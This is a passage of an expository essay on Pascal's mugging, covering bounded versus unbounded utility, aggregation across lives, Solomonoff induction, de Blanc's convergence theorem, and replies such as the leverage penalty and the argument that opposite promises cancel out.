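Balfour's mugger then argues that Pascal would be in this position even without a mugger whose demands he could refuse. Almost anything Pascal does could slightly change the chance of human extinction. For example, if he drives to one shop rather than another, he might pass a diplomatic building and crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a vital peace treaty. The stakes are so high that these tiny differences in probability should decide where he buys his groceries.

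Published estimates make this mugging more believable, but they also fix the size of the prize. If Pascal's credence had been a million times lower, the pint would have saved about three minutes of life in expectation, and he might have kept his £2. Bostrom's mugger could have responded by promising a larger prize, but Balfour's would have had to go beyond the estimates he showed Pascal.

Hiller and Hasan reply that refusing might also bring enormous rewards, an argument that could apply to promises, threats and warnings. In their dialogue, a stranger suggests that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the mugger down. If this is as likely as the mugger keeping his promise, paying does not make the prize any more likely, so p in the acceptance condition is zero. They call this the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection to Pascal's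 Wager.

The reply requires the two possibilities to balance almost perfectly. If the prize is 10¹⁸ days and the price is one day, Pascal should pay if doing so raises his chance of getting the prize by more than one part in 10¹⁸. Hiller and Hasan accept that he might have to pay if the possibilities did not balance, but argue that they do balance when a story violates everything Pascal knows about how the world works, because he then has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing. They do not extend this argument to familiar risks such as the effect of driving on the climate, where one choice is more likely to do harm than the other.

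They think at least some of the risks in Balfour's dialogue also balance. Balfour's Pascal tries a similar argument by inventing an equally far-fetched story in which the other shop's orange branding might make politicians irritable and rash. The mugger agrees that one can tell such a story about any action, but denies that the stories are all equally likely.

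## What could serve as a numeraire without limit

Bostrom's mugger succeeds only when he finds something that Pascal values without limit. To exploit an agent like Lin at any credence, however small, he needs a numeraire with no maximum quantity. Each extra unit must also add the same amount to her expected-utility index, however many she already has.

Many goods meet one requirement and fail the other. Someone might enjoy every hour of sunshine tomorrow equally, but there can't be more than 24 of them. The number of banknotes has no upper limit, but the trillionth may be worth less than the first.

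The second requirement is about what the victim considers possible. The universe may contain too little matter for 10¹⁰⁰ people, but a mugger who claims powers from outside the universe can ignore that limit. The limit protects only a victim who is completely certain of it. Any doubt about it is part of the credence p.

### Money and what it buys

Cramer treated all very large sums of money alike. In the letter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that an enormous prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins.

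Money has a further problem, even for someone whose desires have no limit. Suppose an economy has 1,000 coins and 1,000 loaves of bread for sale, and everyone spends all their money on bread. A loaf then costs one coin. If a stranger gives Lin M newly minted coins, there are 1,000 + M coins to spend on the same 1,000 loaves, and Lin can buy M/(1,000 + M) of the bread.

| New coins | Price of a loaf | Loaves Lin gets | Loaves per new coin |
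|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 99,000 | 100 | 990 | 0.01 |
| 999,999,000 | 1,000,000 | 999.999 | 0.000001 |

Even if Lin values every loaf equally, no number of coins will buy her more than 1,000 loaves. If her credence that a promise of money will be kept is one in a million, she should never give up more than a thousandth of a loaf for it.

Richard Jeffrey made a similar point about the St. Petersburg game. If the treasury paid the winner with a "billion billion dollar bill", inflation would reduce the value of the largest prizes. The encyclopedia replies that the game's designer could allow for inflation. In the bread economy, though, larger payments can't solve the problem, because the mugger would also have to supply more bread, and Lin can eat only so much.

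Bostrom's mugger switches to offering happy days, which avoids both this problem and Pascal's doubts about whether the mugger has 20,000 livres. Happy days don't have to come out of anyone's bank account, and inflation can't erode them. Aumann defended the St. Petersburg game similarly in 1977, pointing out that its prizes could be experiences, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain, rather than commodities. According to the encyclopedia, the prizes could also be days in Heaven, and there is no clear reason why each further day there should be worth less.

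### Happy days for one person

Pascal says that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. One objection is that a very long life would become boring. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, consider the view that, perhaps because of boredom, extra years of happy life eventually have almost no value, but they are sceptical of it. A tedious day isn't a happy one, so boredom may limit the number of happy days a person can have rather than reduce the value of each. A mugger with magical powers could also prevent boredom by erasing memories.

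Erasing memories raises a different problem. Suppose a person can either live out their remaining years normally or repeat the coming year for the same length of time, forgetting it each time. Most people would probably choose the normal life, even if they expected the coming year to be better than average. But if a life's value were just the sum of the values of its years, repeating an above-average year would be the better choice. People seem to care about how their experiences fit together as well as how pleasant each one is. This matters for the mugger's offer because, if a person can have only finitely many different happy days, a long enough life must consist mostly of repeats.

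Health economists often make the same assumption as Pascal, though over much shorter periods. They measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in perfect health. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard model assumes risk neutrality over life years. A patient should therefore be indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none. Studies consistently find that people are not risk neutral in such gambles. The model also caps the value of a year at one QALY, so the only way to gain QALYs without limit is to live longer.

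Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, asked students to imagine they would live to 70 and to choose between drugs that could lengthen or shorten their lives. For the 104 students in the analysis, the value of extra years in full health was close to linear on average. When the researchers fitted a power function to each student's answers, the median exponent was 0.96, where 1 would be exactly linear.

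However, none of the students was individually classified as linear. By this measure, 54 valued each additional year less than the one before, and 50 valued it more. The middle half of the exponents ran from 0.58 to 1.37. With an exponent of 0.58, 2,000 extra days are worth about 1.5 times as much as 1,000, and with 1.37 they are worth about 2.6 times as much. Some of this variation may be noise, and none of it shows how people would value quadrillions of years. The students also gave losses about twice the weight of gains, but a mugger could make up for that by doubling the prize.

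Beckstead and Thomas offer an example that makes a ceiling on the value of happy years look implausible. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ that it works.

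An expected-utility maximiser who would accept every such exchange, however many the devil offered, can't have a ceiling on the value of happy years. But that value doesn't have to be linear in years. The person only has to value ten times as many years slightly more than 1.001 times as much, whereas Pascal values them ten times as much. A logarithmic index has no ceiling either, but someone with that index would stop after about a thousand exchanges.

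### Adding up lives

The mugger can avoid the problems of a single very long life by promising to help many people instead. Beckstead and Thomas note that, on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving n lives by a given amount is n times as good as improving one life by that amount.

This holds for a wider family of views, which Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call additive. An additive view gives each person a number f(w), which depends on their lifetime welfare w, and adds up the numbers. A population of n people who all have welfare w is therefore worth

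n × f(w).

For total utilitarianism, f(w) is w. Critical-level utilitarianism uses w − c, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. Prioritarianism gives more weight to the badly off, so its f flattens as welfare rises. It could have a ceiling, which would limit the value of making one person ever happier, but the value of helping more people would still rise in proportion to their number.

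Average utilitarianism is not additive. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with welfare 1, and compare raising everyone's welfare to 2 with adding n people whose welfare is 1.5. Total utilitarianism favours adding people once n exceeds about 6.7 billion, but average utilitarianism never does, because the average stays below 1.5 however many are added.

Additive views rank populations that are certain to exist, so, like quasilinear preferences, they don't determine attitudes to risk. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare could treat gambles over lives the way either Logan or Eve treats gambles over wealth.

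One argument for additivity is that distant lives should not affect the value of saving a nearby one. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping the billion or so people in extreme poverty could be trivial just because many good things had happened in other galaxies or the distant past. If saving a life is equally valuable whatever happens elsewhere, saving a second life adds as much value as saving the first, because the first is now part of what happens elsewhere. The same is true of every later life, so saving n equally good lives is worth n times as much as saving one.

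Extending this argument to gambles rules out Logan's index but does not immediately rule out Eve's. Adding a fixed number of distant lives to every outcome never changes how she ranks gambles. Her index gives strange results only when the number of distant lives is uncertain. In a version of a case that Beckstead and Thomas describe, she applies her index, with a = 0.01, to the number of people who survive, and must choose between two rescue plans.

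| Survivors | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a distant galaxy, whatever Eve does | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearby, under the first plan | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearby, under the second plan | 0 | 700 | 0 |

The first plan has an expected utility of 0.5000 and the second 0.5005, so Eve prefers a 0.1% chance of saving 700 people to a 50% chance of saving a million. She does so because the million would survive only if 700 strangers in another galaxy also survived. If those strangers were certain to survive, she would choose the first plan. Lin would choose the first plan in either case.

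Still, distant lives may sometimes matter. Suppose a rescuer can save either Alice or Bob and learns that an exact copy of Alice is living safely on another planet. Some people would see this as a reason to save Bob, since a version of Alice will live on. If human lives can differ in only finitely many ways, a large enough population must contain copies, so this objection applies to the mugger's largest numbers.

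A separate argument for linearity starts from what is good for each individual. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger. One plan saves ten of them, chosen by lottery, and another has a 2% chance of saving all 1,000. Each person has a 1% chance of surviving under the first plan and 2% under the second. The second plan is better for everyone, so it seems better overall. If it makes no difference which ten people survive, a 2% chance of saving everyone is also better than saving ten particular people for certain.

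The same reasoning favours a chance p of saving M people over saving c people for certain whenever pM > c, which is the condition for accepting the mugger's offer. Beckstead and Thomas cite a more general result by McCarthy and colleagues that principles of this kind support expected utility theory with an unbounded index. But the example relies on the same people being in danger under both plans, and many choices about the future also affect who will exist.

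### The Linear Utility Hypothesis

If lives count independently wherever they are, and the agent is risk-neutral, a thousand copies of a happy planet have a thousand times the utility of one. Critics of this assumption call it the Linear Utility Hypothesis.

One of their counterexamples is a choice between two futures. In the first, 10¹⁰⁰ people are certain to live long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10% chance that 10¹⁰² people will do so and a 90% chance that humanity will die out immediately. The second future has 10¹⁰¹ happy lives on average, so the hypothesis implies that it is ten times as good. Most people would probably consider choosing it reckless. Distrust of a mugger or of tiny probabilities can't explain their refusal, because the example involves neither.

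Even if extinction is bad in itself, apart from the happy lives it prevents, this extra badness would have to outweigh 10¹⁰¹ happy lives to make the safe option better. If the extra badness has a fixed value, the example can be repeated with a population large enough to outweigh it.

Another defence is that intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. People may offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000, then decide on reflection that saving 20,000 is worth ten times as much. They have reason to correct their intuition because both numbers are tiny compared with the world's bird population, so the value of saving one more bird should hardly change between them. But this reason does not apply to a choice that determines whether humanity has a future.

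The argument from individual chances does not support the gamble either. Everyone alive today would face a 90% chance of immediate death, and most of the 10¹⁰² people would never exist if humanity took the safe option.

Refusing the gamble implies that the larger civilisation is worth less than ten times as much as the smaller one, whereas linear utility would make it worth a hundred times as much. Utility could still be unbounded. If it were proportional to the population raised to the power 0.4, for example, the larger civilisation would be worth only 6.3 times as much as the smaller one. A person with this utility function would refuse the gamble but could still be persuaded by a large enough promise from the mugger. In a discussion of how value varies with resources, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes views on which value rises ever more slowly but without limit as less plausible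 than views with a ceiling.

A stronger argument for linearity is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose utility is a smooth, increasing function of the total number of happy people. If the universe or multiverse is vast, anything people do on Earth may change that total by only a tiny fraction. Even someone with logarithmic utility would then be almost risk-neutral about the lives they could save, just as the value of John's last dollar hardly changes when he buys a bottle of champagne.

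Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several non-additive views. For example, suppose Z people exist whatever we do, with average welfare z. Adding n people with welfare w raises the average by

n(w − z)/(Z + n).

When n is small compared with Z, this is nearly n(w − z)/Z, which is proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then gives almost the same answers as critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of z. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which may include past people, animals and distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population.

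The approximation fails for larger changes. The table compares the value of adding people whose welfare is one unit above the average. The linear and logarithmic measures are scaled to match the average for small additions.

| Added people as a multiple of the existing population | Linear | Logarithmic | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00990 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
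| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Tarsney and Thomas point out that the size of the background population needed depends on the options being compared. For any given promise, a large enough background population makes the linear approximation accurate. But once the victim has settled on a finite background population, the mugger can promise to create far more people than that. If the victim cares about average welfare, creating such people can never be worth more than one unit.

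The choice between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰² people is similarly a small change only if far more than 10¹⁰² people live elsewhere. Someone who was sure of this, and whose utility depended smoothly on the total, should accept the gamble. Even then, the change might not be small if many similar people elsewhere were making the same choice for the same reasons.

### Units of utility

If the victim doesn't value any ordinary good linearly, the mugger can promise utility itself. Bostrom's mugger says he can provide any finite amount of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modern version of the St. Petersburg game in which the prizes are also given in units of utility, with no details about what they consist of. The first requirement is then met by definition, since each unit of utility adds one unit to the index. The second requirement becomes the assumption that the index has no upper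 limit.

A utility index assigns numbers to outcomes, so the mugger can't hand over utility as he could a good. When he promises 100 units, he is promising some outcome whose index is 100 higher. For Logan, such an outcome would multiply his total wealth by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. For Eve, no such outcome exists, because her index never reaches 1, so the mugger can't keep this promise to her however powerful he is. Similarly, if the traveller's best possible holiday is Cardiff, with a utility of 1, nobody can offer her a holiday with a utility of 2.

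The encyclopedia suggests that Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that can produce any pleasurable experience, could supply the prizes in the St. Petersburg game. This works only if there is a possible experience for every level of utility, which someone with a bounded utility index denies.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses introspection to question whether enormous amounts of utility are well defined. Its author tries to imagine better and better worlds, and finds that the improvements seem to approach an optimum, whether they come from adding happy people or from making one person extremely happy. An agent that only wanted more paperclips would find no such optimum, because it could always imagine one more. The author allows that some people's values may be like this agent's. A commenter objects that anyone close to their maximum utility would care less and less about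 each new thing, which the commenter calls "utility death". The author expects the maximum to lie above even their best hopes for humanity, but not wildly above them.

Beckstead and Thomas state the underlying assumption without mentioning units of utility. They call a theory reckless if, for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite payoff that would be better to have with that probability than the first payoff for certain. If the theory ranks gambles by their expected value, it is reckless exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit.

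## Whether belief in the promise falls as fast as the promise grows

Recklessness, as Beckstead and Thomas define it, is about a probability that stays fixed while the payoff grows. The mugger's victim may not have a fixed credence. Let p(M) be Lin's credence that the mugger will deliver M units if she pays. She accepts an offer at price c if

M·p(M) > c,

so she refuses every offer at that price exactly when M·p(M) never exceeds c. In other words, p(M) has to stay at or below c/M however large M becomes.

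Suppose she assigns a credence of 1 in 1,000 to a promise of 100 livres, as Bostrom's Pascal does. The table shows the expected value of larger promises if her credence stays the same, falls in proportion to 1/M, or falls in proportion to 1/M².

| Promise M | p = 1/1,000 | p = 0.1/M | p = 10/M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
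| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.00000001 |

If the wallet's owner has a constant credence in the mugger's promise, she will hand over a wallet containing 10 livres for any promise above 10,000. If her credence falls as 1/M, where M is the amount promised, every promise is worth a tenth of a livre to her. The mugger can still charge her anything less than that, but he can't get more by promising more. If her credence falls as 1/M², larger promises are worth less to her than smaller ones.

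The protection disappears if her credence p falls slightly more slowly. If p is 0.01/√M, quadrupling the promise halves her credence but doubles the expected value, and the mugger can get the wallet by promising just over a million livres. Even if p is 0.05 × log₁₀(M)/M, which falls almost as fast as 1/M, the mugger succeeds with any promise above 10²⁰⁰ livres.

Credences can add up to 1 without falling fast enough to keep the expected number of lives finite. Lin can't give every number N of lives at stake a probability of at least 1/N, because the total would be infinite, but she could concentrate her credence on round numbers. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2ᵏ to there being exactly 10ᵏ lives at stake, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, but each possibility contributes 5ᵏ lives to the expected number, so the sum grows without limit.

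### Shapley's con game

In *The Petersburg Paradox*, Shapley (1972) used disbelief to defend people who value money linearly. He argued that no rational person would pay a large fee to enter the St. Petersburg game because no rational person would believe the promised payoff. The absurd conclusion that a risk-neutral gambler should pay any finite fee depends on the easily overlooked assumption that the gambler believes the promise, so it does not show that anything is wrong with being risk-neutral.

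Suppose Peter has 2²⁴ ducats, nearly 17 million, and hands over everything if he owes more than that. The game is then worth 13 ducats to Paul if he is risk-neutral. Cramer got the same figure by capping utility instead of Peter's fortune. If Peter were 1,024 times as rich, the game would be worth only 5 ducats more.

Paul can put a finite value on the game without knowing how rich Peter is. Suppose he is sure that Peter would pay a prize of one ducat, and his credence that Peter would pay falls by 1% each time the prize doubles. The game is then worth 50 ducats to him, even though he thinks Peter is about 74% likely to pay a prize of a billion ducats.

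Such mild doubts are enough because the coin already limits the chance of winning a prize of M ducats to 1/(2M), even if Peter is honest and infinitely rich. The mugger doesn't toss a coin, so p(M) can fall only through doubts about him. If those doubts lowered Pascal's credence by only 1% each time the promise doubled, the expected value of the promise would still nearly double.

Pascal has good reason to doubt large promises of money, because someone who can pay a million livres may well not have two million. It is less clear why a magician who can provide a quadrillion happy days would struggle to provide two quadrillion. Yet Pascal is safe from arbitrarily large promises only if his credence halves, on average, each time the promise doubles. Shapley's argument justifies disbelief in both cases, but only limited funds make it obvious that the disbelief should grow this fast.

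*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by Aumann. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some outcome is so good that a gamble with that chance of getting it is better than a long and happy life, even if the gamble's other outcome is much worse. Someone who finds this absurd can't answer it by doubting the promise, because the example stipulates the probability. A defender of linear utility could still reply that nobody will ever have good reason to believe in such a chance.

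In his later paper, Shapley separated the objection to valuing money linearly from the objection to unbounded utility. One can cap the prizes in the St. Petersburg game at an unbelievably large amount without weakening the case against linear values. Unbounded utility raises a problem even without a lottery, when someone has to choose from an unlimited menu of ever better outcomes, as in a game he called "Blank Check".

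### Enormous numbers with short descriptions

Solomonoff induction, a standard way of assigning probabilities that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, makes credence fall far too slowly for Lin. It treats hypotheses as computer programs and halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit in its program, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity.

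This penalty works well for most numbers. Specifying a typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits, which lowers the probability by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰, roughly the size of the number itself. But a short program can define some enormous numbers, such as the tower of threes 3^^^3 (also written 3↑↑↑3).

Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to specify, and each of the numbers below takes another 50. Every promise then has an initial probability of 1/2¹⁰⁵⁰, or about 1/10³¹⁶.

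| Lives promised | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰, a googol | 10⁻²¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁶⁸⁴ |
| 10 to the power of a googol, a googolplex | A 1 followed by 316 fewer zeros than a googolplex has |

The story's complexity is a good reason to refuse the promise of a googol lives, but not the larger promises. Dividing 3↑↑↑3 lives by 10³¹⁶ to account for that complexity makes no noticeable difference.

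In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky traces the problem to Solomonoff induction, which measures the length of a program but not the time or memory it uses. A universe with 3↑↑↑3 people in it can therefore be almost as probable as a smaller one with similar laws. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but called this a hack and doubted that it was true. Such a penalty would favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to simulate than real galaxies.

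Changing the programming language doesn't lower the probability enough either. Some languages have no short description of 3↑↑↑3, but a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter, so the description grows by at most the interpreter's length. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the change lowers the probability by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is negligible beside 3↑↑↑3.

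### De Blanc's theorem

The problem does not depend on halving the probability with each bit. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves a result that covers a wide range of penalties for complexity. In his model, an agent's environment is an unknown function that turns each input into an output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, such as pressing a button it has never pressed. He makes these assumptions:

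- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far.
- These probabilities don't fall too fast. If one numbers all possible programs, some computable formula gives a positive lower limit on the probability of each function from its program's number.
- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

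The expected utility of pressing the button is then undefined.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. For any computable function, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many values of n.

Each program that halts gives a hypothesis about the button. The hypothesis is consistent with everything the agent has seen, and it implies that pressing the button leads to an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. Some of these utilities grow as fast as B(n), and the probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate because they stay above a computable lower bound. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

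The same proof works with 1 replaced by any larger number, so M·p(M) has no upper limit for an agent whose utility is the reward itself. de Blanc concludes that, for agents with such beliefs, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The result applies even without a mugger, for example when an agent considers pressing a button it has never tried.

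*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly, and whose utility depends only on what they perceive. De Blanc considers this restriction on utility perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. If utility depends on other things, the theorem does not apply, though he thinks it may be possible to generalise the argument.

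He also mentions that an agent could avoid the problem by considering fewer hypotheses or having an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

### Keeping an open mind

Lin could reject simplicity priors and just decide that p(M) falls as 1/M². This looks open-minded, since she still gives every finite promise some chance. Hájek and Jackson suggest "open-minded" as a more evocative name for regularity, the requirement that only impossibilities have zero probability.

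However, her rule breaks this requirement. If Lin gives a credence of r to the hypothesis that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes, then p(M) is at least r for every M. Unless r is zero, this brings back the problem of a constant credence. Bostrom's Pascal puts r at one in 10 quadrillion.

Giving zero probability to something possible isn't always a mistake. As Hájek and Jackson point out, standard probability theory gives zero probability to a radium atom decaying at exactly noon, although it could happen. Lin might argue that unlimited power is similar, because a being that has it must be able to keep infinitely many ever larger promises. Giving unlimited power zero probability seems more reasonable than giving zero probability to a finite claim, such as that there is a dragon in her garage.

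Hájek and Smithson (2012), in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, describe a conflict between two demands of rationality, that people keep an open mind about matters their evidence has not settled and that they be able to act decisively at least some of the time. These demands conflict because an open-minded person may have to give some probability to playing the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game with losses as well as gains. The Pasadena game's expected utility is undefined, and so is that of any option that might lead to it.

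A mugger could use a similar game, offering to toss a coin until it lands heads and to provide 4ⁿ happy days if the first heads comes on toss n. Suppose Pascal's credence that he will really do this is one in 10 quadrillion. His credence in getting M = 4ⁿ days is then that number divided by 2ⁿ, so it falls only as 1/√M. The chance of a first heads on toss 54 alone adds nearly two happy days to the offer's expected value. Pascal could reply that the mugger might pay only the small prizes, but as long as he gives any credence to the mugger paying them all, his credence in getting M days still falls only as 1/√M.

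Hájek and Smithson propose that credence in such games should be indeterminate, ranging from zero to some positive number. The positive upper end keeps the person's mind open, and the lower end of zero lets them make decisions. If Pascal's credence in the mugger ranged from zero to one in 10 quadrillion, the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days in exchange for one would be worth anything between a loss of one day and a gain of 99.

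He would still need a rule for acting on that range. If he always used the lower end, he would keep his wallet, but he would act just like someone who gave the mugger's promise zero probability. Hájek and Jackson add that supporters of regularity may object to any range that includes zero.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Its author thinks refusing to pay is obviously not irrational, and that such confidence is the most promising way to justify refusing. But the author concedes that someone whose credence falls as the prize grows might still take some long-shot gambles, and that evidence might overcome even a severe penalty on credence in large prizes.

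### The leverage penalty

A penalty on large promises would be less arbitrary if there were an independent reason for it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in response to Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Suppose n people exist and one of them controls the fate of all the others. A person picked at random has a 1/n chance of being that person. Lin should therefore be suspicious of any story that puts her in control, and more suspicious the more people it involves.

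Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. In his calculation, if up to ten people can share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events can determine a person's fate, the chance of being responsible for n people is at most 100/n.

Under the leverage penalty, if Lin's credence in the rest of the mugger's story is q, her credence p(M) in saving M lives is roughly q/M. M·p(M) is then roughly q for every M, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The penalty also avoids de Blanc's theorem, which assumes that one can compute a lower limit on a program's probability from the program's number. The penalty depends on the size of the reward the program produces, and no computable formula can put an upper limit on that size in advance.

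The leverage penalty isn't enough on its own. If Lin gave M lives a probability of 1/M for every M, each possibility would add one life to the average, making it infinite. She would also accept any sufficiently low price. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who won't pay five dollars to save one life on average, because charities offer better value. The victim instead offers a penny for a promise of one five-hundredth as many lives. The penalty makes this smaller promise 500 times as probable, so the penny also saves one life on average, and the victim pays it. Yudkowsky therefore adds a complexity penalty, so that q also shrinks for more complex hypotheses.

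#### Learning from strong evidence

Yudkowsky raised a serious objection to the penalty. Suppose the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky to prove his powers. Lin's initial credence that she could save 3↑↑↑3 people was at most about 1/(3↑↑↑3). By Yudkowsky's generous estimate, everything a person perceives in a century could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶. That is far too little to overcome the penalty, so even after seeing the sky open, she must remain certain that the mugger won't save that many people.

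The problem also affects ordinary science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Since people alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation, a colleague who accepts the leverage penalty has to reject the equations however well they fit.

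The penalty is less of an obstacle when the numbers are only astronomically large. Suppose the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and its fate depends on the 100 billion or so people who have lived on Earth so far. Yudkowsky puts the initial probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes only 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

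Evidence can also lead Lin to pay while she remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. Suppose q is 1 and the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Her credence rises from 1/M to a billion divided by M, so handing over five dollars would now save a billion lives on average. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. In her position, he would conclude that his original credence had been wrong.

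Critics argue that anyone who would react this way never had such a low credence. Suppose Lin thinks she has a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing the sky open, and would give the mugger's story a credence of 1 in 1,000 if she did. Her present credence must then be at least one in a quadrillion, whatever number he names. A promise of more than a quadrillion lives is therefore worth more than one life to her, and larger promises are worth even more.

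Yudkowsky replies that people have limited computing power, so they may need to reconsider their initial credences when they see surprising evidence, but not when someone merely asks them to imagine it. This reply is reasonable for evidence that nobody has thought about, but less convincing once Lin has imagined the gap in the sky and worked out how she would respond, because she has already done the computing.

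The critics also suggest a test of what people really believe. Suppose that, after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if his story is true, a certain outsider will win Saturday's horse race. Someone who still thought the story had a probability of a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip, but most people would probably at least look up the odds.

#### Cases without a random selection

The penalty treats Lin as a random draw from all the people involved, but some stories involve no such draw. Suppose there are M copies of Lin. A powerful being will approach one of them and ask for five dollars, and will kill the rest if she refuses. The other copies will experience nothing similar. If the story is true, any particular copy is unlikely to be the one who controls whether the others live, but one of them certainly will be.

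This matters if Lin chooses a policy for all her copies, as in functional decision theory. Before the being approaches anyone, she can ask whether a copy it approaches should pay. Her answer affects M lives if the story is true, and the probability of the story does not include a factor of 1/M. Meeting the being is strong evidence against the story, since most copies would never meet it, but it does not change which policy was best in advance. An agent that decides only for itself can resist this argument, but must then explain why it should ignore its influence over its copies.

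The rationale also depends on what the mugger promises. Paperclips don't make decisions, so an agent that wants more of them has no obvious reason to think it could have been one of them. Yudkowsky's more general version counts causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, rather than people. On this version, an agent is unlikely to be in a position to affect M other nodes, whether or not they are people.

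Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal himself, so there aren't a quadrillion other people whom Pascal might have been. A defender of the penalty could treat today as a random draw from all the days of Pascal's life. If that life will last 10¹⁸ days, the chance that today is the day of the mugging is one in 10¹⁸. But if the mugger instead promised one moment of pleasure 10¹⁸ times as intense as an ordinary one, there would be no extra days or people to draw from.

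### Opposite promises

The idea that an opposite outcome is equally likely requires the same condition in another form. Let a(M) be the chance that Lin gets the prize if she pays, and b(M) the chance that she gets it if she refuses. She is safe at price c only if

M·[a(M) − b(M)] ≤ c

for every M. The two chances don't have to be exactly equal, but as M grows, any advantage from paying has to shrink at least as fast as 1/M.

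Yudkowsky's 2007 post contrasts this with the original Pascal's Wager. In the original, one can imagine a god who rewards only atheists, and it is easy to argue that the infinite rewards cancel out because they are all supposedly the same size. Finite rewards cancel only if the probabilities match.

The idea that possible rewards and punishments balance out is most convincing if nobody has made a promise. Hájek and Jackson observe that a random stranger in a crowd might also have the powers that Bostrom's mugger claims. Pascal could offer the stranger his wallet in the hope of a reward, but the stranger might equally punish him with many days of misery, and it is hard to see how the calculation would come out. With no evidence about what the stranger wants, Pascal has little reason to favour either possibility.

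A mugger's threat is some evidence that he will carry it out. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, one reader argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so someone who threatens to kill unless he is paid is more likely to kill if he isn't paid than if he is. Another replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so what we know about people may not apply to him. If that claim is false, he has told an outrageous lie for profit and deserves no trust. The first reader can accept that the link between threats and actions is weaker for such beings, as long as it isn't zero.

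Even a very weak connection between the mugger's words and his plans is enough to make a large promise worth paying for. Suppose that before he speaks, Lin gives a credence of 10⁻²⁰ to his rewarding her if she pays and the same credence to his rewarding her if she refuses. She thinks he is 1% more likely to say what he says if he plans to reward paying than if he plans to reward refusing. After he speaks, her two credences differ by about 10⁻²², so a promise of slightly more than 10²² happy days is worth a day to her. To refuse every promise, however large, she would have to think that his words become less and less informative as he names larger numbers.

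There is some reason to think that belief in the promise falls as fast as the promise grows. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, and one reader of the 2007 post suggested that even a mugger with real powers would exaggerate them to get more money. This gives Lin good grounds to discount the exact number. It doesn't show that paying and refusing are equally likely to bring the prize, since a mugger who exaggerates may still prefer to reward people who pay.

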